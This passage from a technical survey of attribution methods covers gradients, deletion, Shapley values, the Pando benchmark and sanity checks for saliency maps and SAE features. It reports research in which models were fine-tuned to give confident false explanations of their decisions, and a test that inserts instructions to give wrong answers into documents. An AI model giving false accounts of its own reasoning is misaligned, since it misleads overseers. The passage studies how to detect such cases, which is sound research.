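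An output-only method can't produce such a graph. In the three-token example, the feature contributed 0.8 to the logit for "cat" and nothing to the logit for "dog". With attention held fixed, deleting token 1 switches the feature off and lowers the logit for "cat" from 4.6 to 2.2. A third of that drop came through the feature, but the logit alone doesn't show how much came through each path. The logit for "dog" stays at 4.2, so someone who looked only at "dog" would not notice that the feature had switched off.

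Most methods use the probability that the model gives to its own response, which some commercial services don't reveal. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) adapts its method to such services by measuring how closely the wording of the new response matches that of the old one.

### Deleting tokens, averaging and fitting

Let $v(S)$ be the quantity of interest when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present. It can be the probability of a response or, for someone with access to the internals, the activation of a feature. Leave-one-out, also called occlusion, gives token $i$ the score

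$$s_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

where $N$ is the full set of tokens.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, also considers what a token adds when other tokens are missing. Starting from an empty input, one adds the tokens back in some order and records how much $v$ changes when token $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

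$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$.

To apply both methods to the three-token feature, we set absent tokens to zero vectors and keep the attention weights fixed. The feature's activation then doesn't depend on token 3. It is 0.7 when token 1 is present without token 2, 0.4 when both are present, and 0 when token 1 is absent.

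The leave-one-out scores are the deletion effects from earlier, 0.4 for token 1 and −0.3 for token 2. For the Shapley values, only the order of tokens 1 and 2 matters. Token 1 raises the activation by 0.7 if it is added before token 2 and by 0.4 if it is added after, which averages to 0.55. Token 2 has no effect if it is added before token 1 and lowers the activation by 0.3 if it is added after, which averages to −0.15.

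| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.533 | −0.133 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.55 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.4 |

Leave-one-out gives the exact effect of deleting a single token, unlike gradient × input, but its scores don't sum to the activation. Shapley values do, and they differ slightly from integrated gradients because computing them means inserting whole tokens one at a time instead of scaling all of them together.

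A third approach is to fit a simple model, or surrogate, to many partly deleted inputs:

$$v(S) \approx c + \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score for token $i$. An ordinary least-squares fit to all eight subsets of the three tokens gives weights of 0.55, −0.15 and 0, with $c = 0.075$. The weights equal the Shapley values here because only two tokens interact, but they can differ in general. The fit is approximate and predicts an activation of 0.475 on the full input, where the actual activation is 0.4.

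KernelSHAP weights the subsets so that the fitted scores are exactly the Shapley values, giving the most weight to very small and very large subsets. In practice, it samples subsets and needs a forward pass for each one. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) notes that an accurate estimate can take thousands of passes for one input. LIME and ContextCite, which builds on it, instead fit a sparse linear model, which pushes the weights of unimportant passages to zero.

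A linear surrogate can't represent an effect that two words have only in combination. SPEX, an earlier method, looks for such interactions but needs tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs a tenth as many. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, then extracts the interactions from the trees. This works because when several words interact in a language model, smaller groups of those words tend to interact too. *ProxySPEX* reproduced the model's outputs 20 percent more faithfully than methods that score each input separately.

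### Redundant information

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 if either "colour" or "organise" is in the text, and 0 otherwise. If both words are present, deleting either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, because each word switches the feature on in half of the orders in which the words can be added.

Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters for attributing outputs. They inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at five random places in long documents, then tried to find the passages responsible for that answer. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Precision is the share of reported passages that contained part of the inserted text.

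| Method | Precision | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 455.9 |
| ContextCite, 500 masked inputs | 0.72 | 410.7 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 |

Leave-one-out did badly because four copies of the instruction remained after each deletion. Giving the model one passage at a time did very well because each copy was enough alone. That method would fail if the answer followed only from two passages together. The gradient score in this test was the length of the gradient, summed over the tokens in a passage. It measures sensitivity, so its poor result is weak evidence about gradient × input or RelP.

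TracLLM divides the document into groups of passages and scores each group. It keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups, splits each in half, and repeats the scoring and selection until every remaining group is a single passage. When it uses Shapley values, it averages only the largest fifth of a group's contributions, on the grounds that a passage often adds something only when a particular other passage is already there. Wang and colleagues proved that if $K$ is at least the number of responsible passages, the search with ordinary Shapley values finds all of them when the model needs every one or when any one is enough.

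Information in a passage can also be redundant because the model learned it in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that such a passage can support an answer and still get a score near zero. They fine-tuned models on text that supplied this kind of information and compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 across the four methods tested, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

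Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure of the methods, because the passage supports the answer just as well after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning changes the model, and if its answer no longer depends on the passage, a low score correctly predicts that deleting the passage will have little effect. A low score is not evidence that the passage is irrelevant. Reading hidden units could help, because a feature might respond strongly to the passage even when the answer no longer depends on it. An output-only method would miss that response.

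A model's own response can also create redundancy. Suppose a model writes an intermediate result and then uses it in its final answer. If someone deletes a number from the prompt but keeps the written response fixed, the model can still use the intermediate result, so the final answer barely changes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) handles this by also scoring the influence of earlier generated tokens and tracing it back to the prompt.

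For example, suppose the final token draws 0.1 of its influence directly from prompt token A, 0.4 from prompt token B and 0.5 from an intermediate token, which draws 0.8 from A and 0.2 from B. The total for A is $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5$, five times its direct score. Counting this indirect influence improved the faithfulness of existing methods by up to 40 percent on average. But the method sets negative scores to zero, so it can't represent a word that suppresses another. Indirect influence should also be counted for a feature that fires late in a model's response, because the feature's immediate cause may be something the model wrote.

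### Edited text that nobody would write

Deleting a word often makes the sentence ungrammatical, and it shifts every later word one position to the left. A change in a feature's activation may then reflect the broken grammar or the shift as well as the missing word.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) avoids the shift by leaving the token in place but stopping every other position from attending to it. The other positions then compute exactly what they would on the shortened text with the original position numbers. This still leaves a gap in the sentence. *Neuron to Graph* avoids the gap by replacing the token with a likely substitute, but the score then depends on which substitute the procedure chose.

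*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines a token's score without relying on a particular substitute. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability given the whole prompt and its probability given the prompt with that token unknown. By the rules of probability, the second probability is an average over all the tokens that could have been in that position, weighted by how likely each one is. If the response has a probability of 0.6 with the actual token and 0.2 on average, the score is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The same average would make sense for a feature's activation.

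*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) keeps every word and adds random noise to its embedding. For each token, it searches for the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and records how much the probability of the prediction falls. With ten noise vectors and ten search steps for each, the method takes about a hundred runs per token. It needs access to the embeddings, so it isn't an output-only method.

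Noiser had higher average faithfulness than nine other methods across three tasks and six models. Occlusion came second on the two tasks with longer texts, ahead of gradient × input, but did worse than gradient × input on short factual prompts. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues measured faithfulness by masking random parts of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's score. This masking is closer to adding noise than to deleting a word, so the test probably favours their method.

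### How many runs each method takes

Gradient attribution needs one backward pass for each activation it explains. Deletion needs one forward pass for each input position, and that pass measures the position's effect on every feature. Explaining $m$ activations on a text of $n$ positions therefore takes $m$ backward passes with gradients or $n$ forward passes with deletion. If both kinds of pass take about the same time, deletion is faster when $m$ exceeds $n$.

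Deletion also measures effects instead of estimating them. On a long text, deleting whole sentences instead of single tokens takes fewer runs but gives coarser scores. In a model that reads from left to right, a deletion doesn't change the computation for earlier tokens, so software can reuse it. Testing every single-letter mutation of a DNA sequence takes three runs per position, one for each alternative letter.

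Output-only methods don't get this saving across features, because each run yields only the output, but they work without access to the model's internals. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) timed two of them on language models that answer questions by choosing from a fixed list of options, using documents with about 37 passages on average. Leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as the paper's own method, and ContextCite with 128 masked inputs took 68 to 88 times as long.

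Cheng and colleagues train a linear probe to predict leave-one-out scores from the model's attention weights. The trained probe needs no extra model runs and adds 2 to 7 percent to the model's answering time. Although the probe learned only from leave-one-out scores, it found human-annotated evidence more often than leave-one-out did on 20 of 24 models. Leave-one-out was weaker where the evidence appeared twice, where the model could answer without the document, and where other passages also held evidence. The comparison with human annotations tests whether the passages support the answer, and Cheng and colleagues say they are not trying to find what influenced the model.

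Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, use only the text of prompts and responses, without probabilities. They train one network to distinguish real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones. A second network learns to select the prompt sentences that the first scores as most compatible with a chosen part of the response. After training, an explanation needs no further queries to the language model. However, the final step does not test how changing the prompt would affect the response, so a sentence can get a high score because it is about the same subject as the response. Rezaee and colleagues therefore call their attributions observational rather than causal.

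| Method | Model runs per explanation | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per passage, plus the original | Output |
| Sampled Shapley values | Number of random orders × number of passages | Output |
| ContextCite | 64 by default | Output |
| TracLLM with Shapley values | Grows with the logarithm of the number of passages | Output |
| *ProxySPEX* | Thousands | Output |
| Attention probe of Cheng and colleagues | None beyond the original | Attention weights |
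| Trained selector of Rezaee and colleagues | None after training | Text |

Liaw and colleagues combine deletion with gradients. They give each token a weight that varies smoothly from fully present to fully masked, and expand the output as a Taylor series in those weights. An ordinary backward pass gives the first-order term exactly, and derivatives in random directions estimate the higher-order terms. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of model evaluations needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the text. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of evaluations grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, and they proved that no method with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

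Liaw and colleagues have so far tested this on only one prompt with 12 passages, and they say that deleting each passage in turn may be faster in that case. The theory allows any single number as the target, provided it varies smoothly, so a feature's pre-activation should qualify. However, they tested only the log-probability of a response.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

When an interpretability tool seems to reveal how a model makes a decision, the person using it might have learned just as much by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, April 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a benchmark to separate what a tool adds from what the model's answers and explanations already provide.

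They also state the idea as a bound. Let $D$ be a set of example inputs with the model's answers, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of an interpretability tool, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve in predicting $Y$, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}.$$

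The term $I$ is the information that the tool gives about the answer beyond what everything else provides. The tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 10 percentage points when $I$ is 0.02 nats, and not at all when $I$ is zero.

#### How the benchmark works

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to follow a different hidden rule. The rules cover three scenarios: buying a car, choosing a film, and judging whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten named fields, such as a car's brand, mileage and price, and the model answers yes or no. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields.

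A third of the models also learned to explain their true rule. Another third learned to give a confident explanation based on a different rule that shared no fields with the true one. The rest had no training in explanation.

For each hidden model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs. It wrote a guess at the rule, and a second language model applied that guess to 90 other inputs. Accuracy is the share of the hidden model's answers that the second model predicted correctly. Field F1 combines precision and recall to measure how well the fields named in the guess match the ones that matter.

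The gradient methods used the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" as their attribution target. The plain method computes the length of the gradient at each token and sums these lengths over a field's tokens. The other method uses RelP in the backward pass. Both explain an output, so the benchmark doesn't test whether gradients can find what activates a feature.

#### Results

The table gives averages over all scenarios and rule sizes. "None", "true" and "false" refer to the explanations that the models learned to give.

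| Information added to the ten examples | Accuracy, none | Accuracy, true | Accuracy, false | F1, none | F1, true | F1, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6% | 60.1% | 64.2% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7% | 80.5% | 56.2% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6% | 71.4% | 73.7% |
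| SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2% | 58.2% | 64.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% | 57.0% | 65.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% | 60.4% | 65.1% |

Zhong and colleagues got explanations by starting the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue. These explanations worked better than any of the interpretability tools when they were true, but worse than the examples alone when they were false. RelP and the plain gradient helped in all three conditions, while circuit tracing and the logit lens, which converts intermediate vectors into logits, did not reliably help.

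RelP helps much more with finding the right fields than with predicting answers. Without explanations, it added 16.8 points to F1 but only 4.7 to accuracy. A person who knows that a rule depends on price and mileage still has to work out the thresholds, which the scores don't include. When the rule had four fields, RelP improved F1 by 22.7 points, but every method's accuracy was between 57 and 61 percent.

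The accuracy gain also looks less impressive next to a baseline that uses no internals and no language model. The baseline generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and combines their votes. It scored 77.1 percent without explanations and 78.5 percent with false ones, slightly below RelP in both cases but above the plain gradient with false explanations. The baseline has an unfair advantage because it assumes the rule is a decision tree. But its result suggests that the language model could have learned more from the ten examples, and that a tool's accuracy gain partly reflects how poorly the model used them without it. RelP has a clearer lead on F1, where the tree baseline scored 68.0 percent without explanations.

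#### What the scores measure

Zhong and colleagues then asked why the gradient methods helped. They took each method's scores for the five two-valued fields in the 80 car models without explanations, and divided the variance into the parts due to which field it was, its value, and whether the rule used it.

| Score | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
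| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| SAE features ranked by distinctiveness | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

More than half of the variance in RelP's scores came from whether the field mattered to the decision. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, so the same fields tended to score high in every model. In a separate test on all ten fields, RelP distinguished relevant from irrelevant fields with an average AUC of 0.90, and the plain gradient did so with 0.85. Every score based on SAE features had an AUC of 0.50 or 0.51, which is about chance.

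The null result for gradient-ranked SAE features is the most relevant one for this subject, but it could reflect how the fields were scored. Zhong and colleagues suggest that SAE features do not break the gradient into useful parts. However, they computed a field's score by adding up the features whose written descriptions mentioned that field. The gradient-ranked features averaged only about 0.2 to 0.3 such mentions per field, so a field's score was usually close to zero whether or not the field mattered. Even if the ranking had found the right features, descriptions such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions" would have hidden this.

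The result therefore shows that these features and their existing descriptions didn't help anyone find the rule, but not whether the gradient picked out features that carried the decision. Attributing each feature's activation to the input would show which field's tokens activated it, without relying on a description, but the benchmark doesn't include this. The SAEs also came from the original Gemma model, before fine-tuning. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, which might have kept the features more applicable, made no clear difference.

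#### Limits of the benchmark

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are artificial, their fields have explicit labels, and they test only one small, lightly fine-tuned model. In real cases, the relevant information may be implicit or spread over many parts of the input. Accuracy also depends on how well GPT-5.1 uses a tool's output, which is one reason they report F1 and the variance analysis. They argue that the failures are still worrying because most tools added nothing even under these favourable conditions.

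Zhong and colleagues also mention that nobody in the benchmark can choose which inputs to try. Gradients were useful because the language model had ten random examples and could not alter them. The correct answers for F1, however, came from outputs alone. Zhong and colleagues changed each field 10,000 times while keeping the others fixed, and counted it as relevant if the model's answer changed more than 1 percent of the time. With enough freely chosen queries, an auditor could find the same fields from the outputs, but would still not know which hidden features led to the decision.

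## Sanity checks and tests against known answers

Attribution maps tend to look plausible, so looking at them is a poor way to tell whether a method works. Researchers have developed two kinds of test that rely less on appearance. In the first, they damage the model and check whether the map changes. In the second, they use a model, or an edit to the input, for which they already know the right answer.

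### Scrambling the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that an explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. Their first test replaces trained weights with random ones and recomputes the saliency map for the same image. The cascading version starts at the output layer and randomizes one more layer at each step until every layer is random. The independent version randomizes a single layer and keeps the trained weights in the others.

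The second test trains a new network of the same design on shuffled labels. The network memorizes the labels, reaching over 95 percent accuracy on its training images, but does no better than guessing on new ones. Its attribution maps shouldn't resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels.

In every experiment the attribution target was a classifier's output. The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps hardly changed even after the weights in every layer were randomized, and they still highlighted plausible parts of the image when the classifier had been trained on shuffled labels.

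Gradient × input and integrated gradients still showed the recognizable shape of a bird in one image after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the ranking of their absolute scores stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The difference arises because both methods multiply by the input. The background of a handwritten digit consists of zeros, so the product is zero there whatever the gradient is, and the digit shows up even if the gradient is pure noise.

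This causes less trouble with text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the cascading test on a BERT model that classifies film reviews. The median similarity between the integrated gradients scores before and after scrambling was close to zero. They think this is because a token's score sums over all its embedding coordinates, and positive and negative products cancel. They still recommend comparing scores with and without the multiplication. That seems sensible for hidden units too, since a token whose embedding has an unusually large norm will tend to get a large positive or negative score even from a random gradient.

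### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

Adebayo and colleagues compared some of the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, and the two looked strikingly similar. Someone who expects a classifier to use the outline of a bird will see that outline in either picture and may take it as confirmation.

A very small network shows where the edges come from. It applies one 3 × 3 filter $w$ everywhere in an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at pixel $u$ is

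$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_u} = \sum_{v \in N(u)} a_v\, w_{v-u},$$

where $N(u)$ is the 3 × 3 block of locations centred on $u$, and $a_v$ is 1 if the ReLU at location $v$ is on and 0 if it is off. The gradient therefore depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform region all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge some are on and others off, and the value changes. This happens even if the filter is random.

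*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* gives the stronger result that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input image, whichever class is chosen. A random filter that fires on an image patch is more likely to point in the same direction as the patch than away from it, and the average of many such filters is roughly a multiple of the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals on the backward pass, so it adds up filters that fired, all with positive weights. The true gradient gives the filters weights of both signs, so their contributions cancel and leave noise. For 3 × 3 filters on colour images, about a thousand filters are enough for a good recovery.

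### Objections to the tests

The outcome of a sanity check can depend on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an image of a digit contains only the digit. A random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to it, so even a correct method could give similar maps for both.

They designed tasks where the right maps should differ. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on both tasks, and in the second it highlighted only the espresso.

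These results are compatible with the theory, which describes random networks. A trained network may learn to switch off the ReLUs that respond to baboons, in which case guided backpropagation could not recover the baboons. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they worry that too many methods pass once the task is suitable, so the test may be too weak to help choose between them. Their evidence is a few example maps.

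Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to scoring attribution methods by how much their maps change as a network's layers are randomized from the top down. Noise gets the best possible score, because two unrelated noisy maps have nothing in common. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are often noisy, so gradient methods can score well for this reason.

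A correct map should also stay partly the same when the upper layers are randomized. If the intact lower layers don't respond to a pixel, nothing above them can, so the pixel should score zero before and after. Strong activations tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues proved that if a random layer receives two equal-sized groups of activations, one at least ten times as strong as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3 percent chance of making the larger positive contribution to a given neuron. Skip connections preserve even more. After Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier, its 1,000 class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

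The test can therefore disagree with direct measurements. Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images with blurred copies and found that guided backpropagation predicted the effects better than the plain gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) also report that guided backpropagation scored better than integrated gradients on a similar test, although they chose the layer for guided backpropagation to suit the benchmark.

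*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports rank correlations between attribution maps before and after randomizing a network's last layer. The correlation was 0.30 for both the gradient and integrated gradients, and 0.49 for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out measures how the output changes when each part of the input is deleted, so its higher correlation can't mean that it ignores the model.

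Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomization affects a map at all. They add that randomizing from the bottom up may give different results, because it destroys the strong activations that a top-down cascade preserves.

### Applying the test to one feature

Attribution for a hidden feature involves only the layers below it, so the feature's encoder row acts as the top layer. Randomizing from the top down starts with that row, while randomizing the layers below the feature is closer to randomizing from the bottom up. Shuffling labels has no direct equivalent because an SAE trains without labels.

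For a feature with encoder row $w$, the gradient of the pre-activation with respect to token $i$ is $J_i^\top w$, where $J_i$ is the model's Jacobian from that token to the position where the feature fires. Every feature at that position shares the same Jacobians, so if the Jacobians mostly determine the attribution map, many features will get nearly the same map.

The three-token example is an extreme case. The table compares the feature, whose encoder row is (1, −1), with a control whose row is (1, 1).

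| Token | Length of gradient, feature | Length of gradient, control | Score, feature | Score, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0 | 2.2 |

The gradient lengths are identical in both rows, so a heatmap of them would show how much of each token reaches position 3 but not what this feature reads there. The signed scores differ between the rows. Token 1 scores 1.2 in both, so that score may be correct for this feature, but it isn't specific to the feature.

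A version of this test for neurons predates the sanity checks. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the forward pass of an image classifier fixed and changed only the neuron they traced back. They used the most active neuron, another neuron chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all neurons. The maps, including those of the plain gradient, barely differed, especially in deep layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the maps depended mainly on which ReLUs and pooling connections were active for that image. They compared the maps by eye, and signed scores might have differed more.

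No one appears to have published these tests for the input attributions of SAE features, so the three controls below are designs rather than established results.

#### Scrambling the layers below

One check is to keep the feature's encoder row and randomize the weights of the layers between the embeddings and the feature. The feature will often be off in the randomized model, so the attribution target should be its pre-activation. If the signed scores keep their ranking, they probably reflect the embeddings and the architecture, for example that early tokens can reach more positions. A change in ranking makes that explanation much less likely.

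The score of the token where the feature fires needs separate treatment. Residual connections carry that token's embedding directly to the feature in both models, so part of its score should remain.

#### Replacing the encoder row

This control leaves the model intact and replaces $w$ with a random direction of the same length. If the resulting map is similar to the original, the scores reflect how information reaches the position rather than what the feature responds to.

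A random direction may be too easy to distinguish from a real feature, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular to the directions that the model's activations occupy. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) discusses this problem for interventions that add a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream. It therefore adds a second control that uses 20 other live features from the same SAE, with the same intervention size.

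The control's threshold also matters if the target is the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) describes a random encoder whose features all shared one threshold, set so that about as many features were active per token as in the real SAE. The averages were close (122.6 and 127.8), but the random encoder's median was 50, and 11 percent of its features never fired on the sample. For a single feature, a better threshold would make the control fire as often as the feature does.

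Even a random direction may have an interpretable pattern of activity. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which the encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The control can therefore produce a sensible-looking map even when the attribution method works, so the comparison has to be numerical.

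#### Using another active feature

A second feature that fires at the same position is probably the fairest control, because its encoder row is also learned and it is active on the same text. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses a related control to test a method for matching features between SAEs, moving the encoder rows and biases to different features while leaving the decoder directions in place. The paper also rescales features without changing their contributions, so the result should not change.

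If two features get nearly identical maps, the maps may reflect the position rather than the features, or the features may have the same trigger. A researcher can distinguish these explanations by deleting tokens and measuring how each deletion affects both features. If the two features respond differently, but feature B's scores predict the effects on feature A as well as A's own scores do, then A's map contains little information specific to A.

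These controls can't show that the scores are right, because a method could pass all of them while giving large scores to the wrong words, as long as those words differed across features and models.

### Networks built by hand

To show that a score is right, researchers need to know the correct answer. Pando trained models to follow hidden rules. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, October 2026) went further and set every weight by hand. It built 14 graph neural networks, each of which detects one chemical motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds. Each atom in these networks repeatedly receives messages from its neighbours. The weights turn the messages into a logic circuit, so that an atom ends up with a positive value in every coordinate only if it belongs to a complete motif.

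The networks made no errors on millions of real molecules, so the network's rule can't explain why an attribution method gives a high score to an atom outside the motif. Matuszek and colleagues counted a method as perfect on a motif if it ranked every atom in the motif above every other atom in all tested molecules containing that motif.

#### Max-pooling and saturation

Each network came in two versions, which differ in how they combine the atoms' values into one output. The first takes the maximum over all atoms. If a molecule contains the motif twice, the gradient flows only to the copy with the larger value, so the other copy gets no credit.

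Whether the weaker copy's score of zero is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. The benchmark counts both copies as correct because both satisfy the rule. But deleting the weaker copy wouldn't change the maximum, so zero is the correct score for the effect of that deletion. Gradients through a maximum, including one taken over several token positions, can miss parts of a text that could have activated a feature.

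The second version computes a smooth form of "or" that can't exceed 1. Once it detects a motif, it outputs exactly 1, and a small change to any atom has no effect. As with a closed gate, the gradient is zero, and both saliency and gradient × input failed even though the network detects its motif perfectly.

#### Leaks in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients did much better with the second version, ranking the atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 motifs. For one of the others, it ranked an atom outside the motif too high in about 15 percent of molecules. For another, this happened in only two molecules, and Matuszek and colleagues traced it to a carbon atom outside the motif that scored higher than some atoms inside it, although changing that carbon alone never changed the answer.

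A function of two inputs shows how this can happen. Let

$$f = \min\big(1,\; x_1(1 + x_2)\big),$$

where each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The answer is 1 whenever $x_1$ is present and 0 whenever it is absent, so $x_2$ never matters. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline raises both inputs together, and $f$ reaches 1 when they are at about 0.62. Before that point, a larger $x_2$ raises the answer, and these gradients give $x_2$ a score of 0.19. The other 0.81 goes to $x_1$. The scores satisfy completeness, yet almost a fifth of the credit goes to an input that has no effect on any real case.

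Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made the leak worse by adding redundant computations to one network. The additions left its answer on every real molecule unchanged but spread the attribution over neighbouring atoms. Two networks that behave identically on all real inputs can therefore get different scores, because integrated gradients also depends on inputs that could never occur.

These networks resemble a feature more closely than an image classifier does, because each one only detects a pattern. A feature that depends on saturated neurons could show the same leak. The benchmark shows that these failures are possible and how they arise, but Matuszek and colleagues don't claim that they are common in trained networks, and they warn against using the benchmark to rank methods.

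### Known edits and SAE features

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested three methods on SAE features in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They attributed an output to features, so they didn't test whether the methods can find the words that activate a feature.

The researchers used layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and short film reviews. They trained probes on the SAE features active at each review's last token to predict whether the review was positive. Then they used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input to divide each probe's output among the features. To measure a feature's effect, they altered its activation and recorded how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

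For a probe with a hidden layer, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 over 116 features. They agreed much less with the measured effects. When Xie and Al-Moubayed amplified features at the last token, the correlations with the size of the effect were 0.28 for both SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient × input. The correlations with the direction of the effect were slightly below zero for all three methods.

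The agreement between methods is not enough to show that they are right, but their poor match with interventions could have other causes. The scores explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2, and the probe may rely on features that GPT-2 doesn't use when it chooses between those two words. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested a linear probe, for which all three methods give exact Shapley values. The correlation was still only 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction, which approximation error can't explain.

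The way they averaged the scores probably contributed. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in two random samples of reviews. The expected difference is zero, so the sign of the score is largely due to chance. The probe's raw weights, which avoid this problem, had a 0.41 correlation with direction. By contrast, Zhang and Wang attributed the same output they measured, so their gradient estimates for SAE features in the same model matched the true effects almost perfectly.

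Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test with a known answer, using 100 pairs of sentences. They made each pair by adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or by deleting the only sentiment word from a review. They then checked whether the scores could identify the features whose activations had changed. SHAP had an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance.

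Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler explanation may also be that the features that responded to the missing word are mostly off after a deletion, so a method that multiplies by the activation gives them small scores, whereas the features that respond to an inserted clause are active and can get large ones. If so, attributing the shortened sentence is the wrong way to find what was lost, and it would be better to attribute the original sentence with the shortened one as the baseline.

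All these results come from one model, one SAE, one layer and one task.

### Deletion and insertion tests

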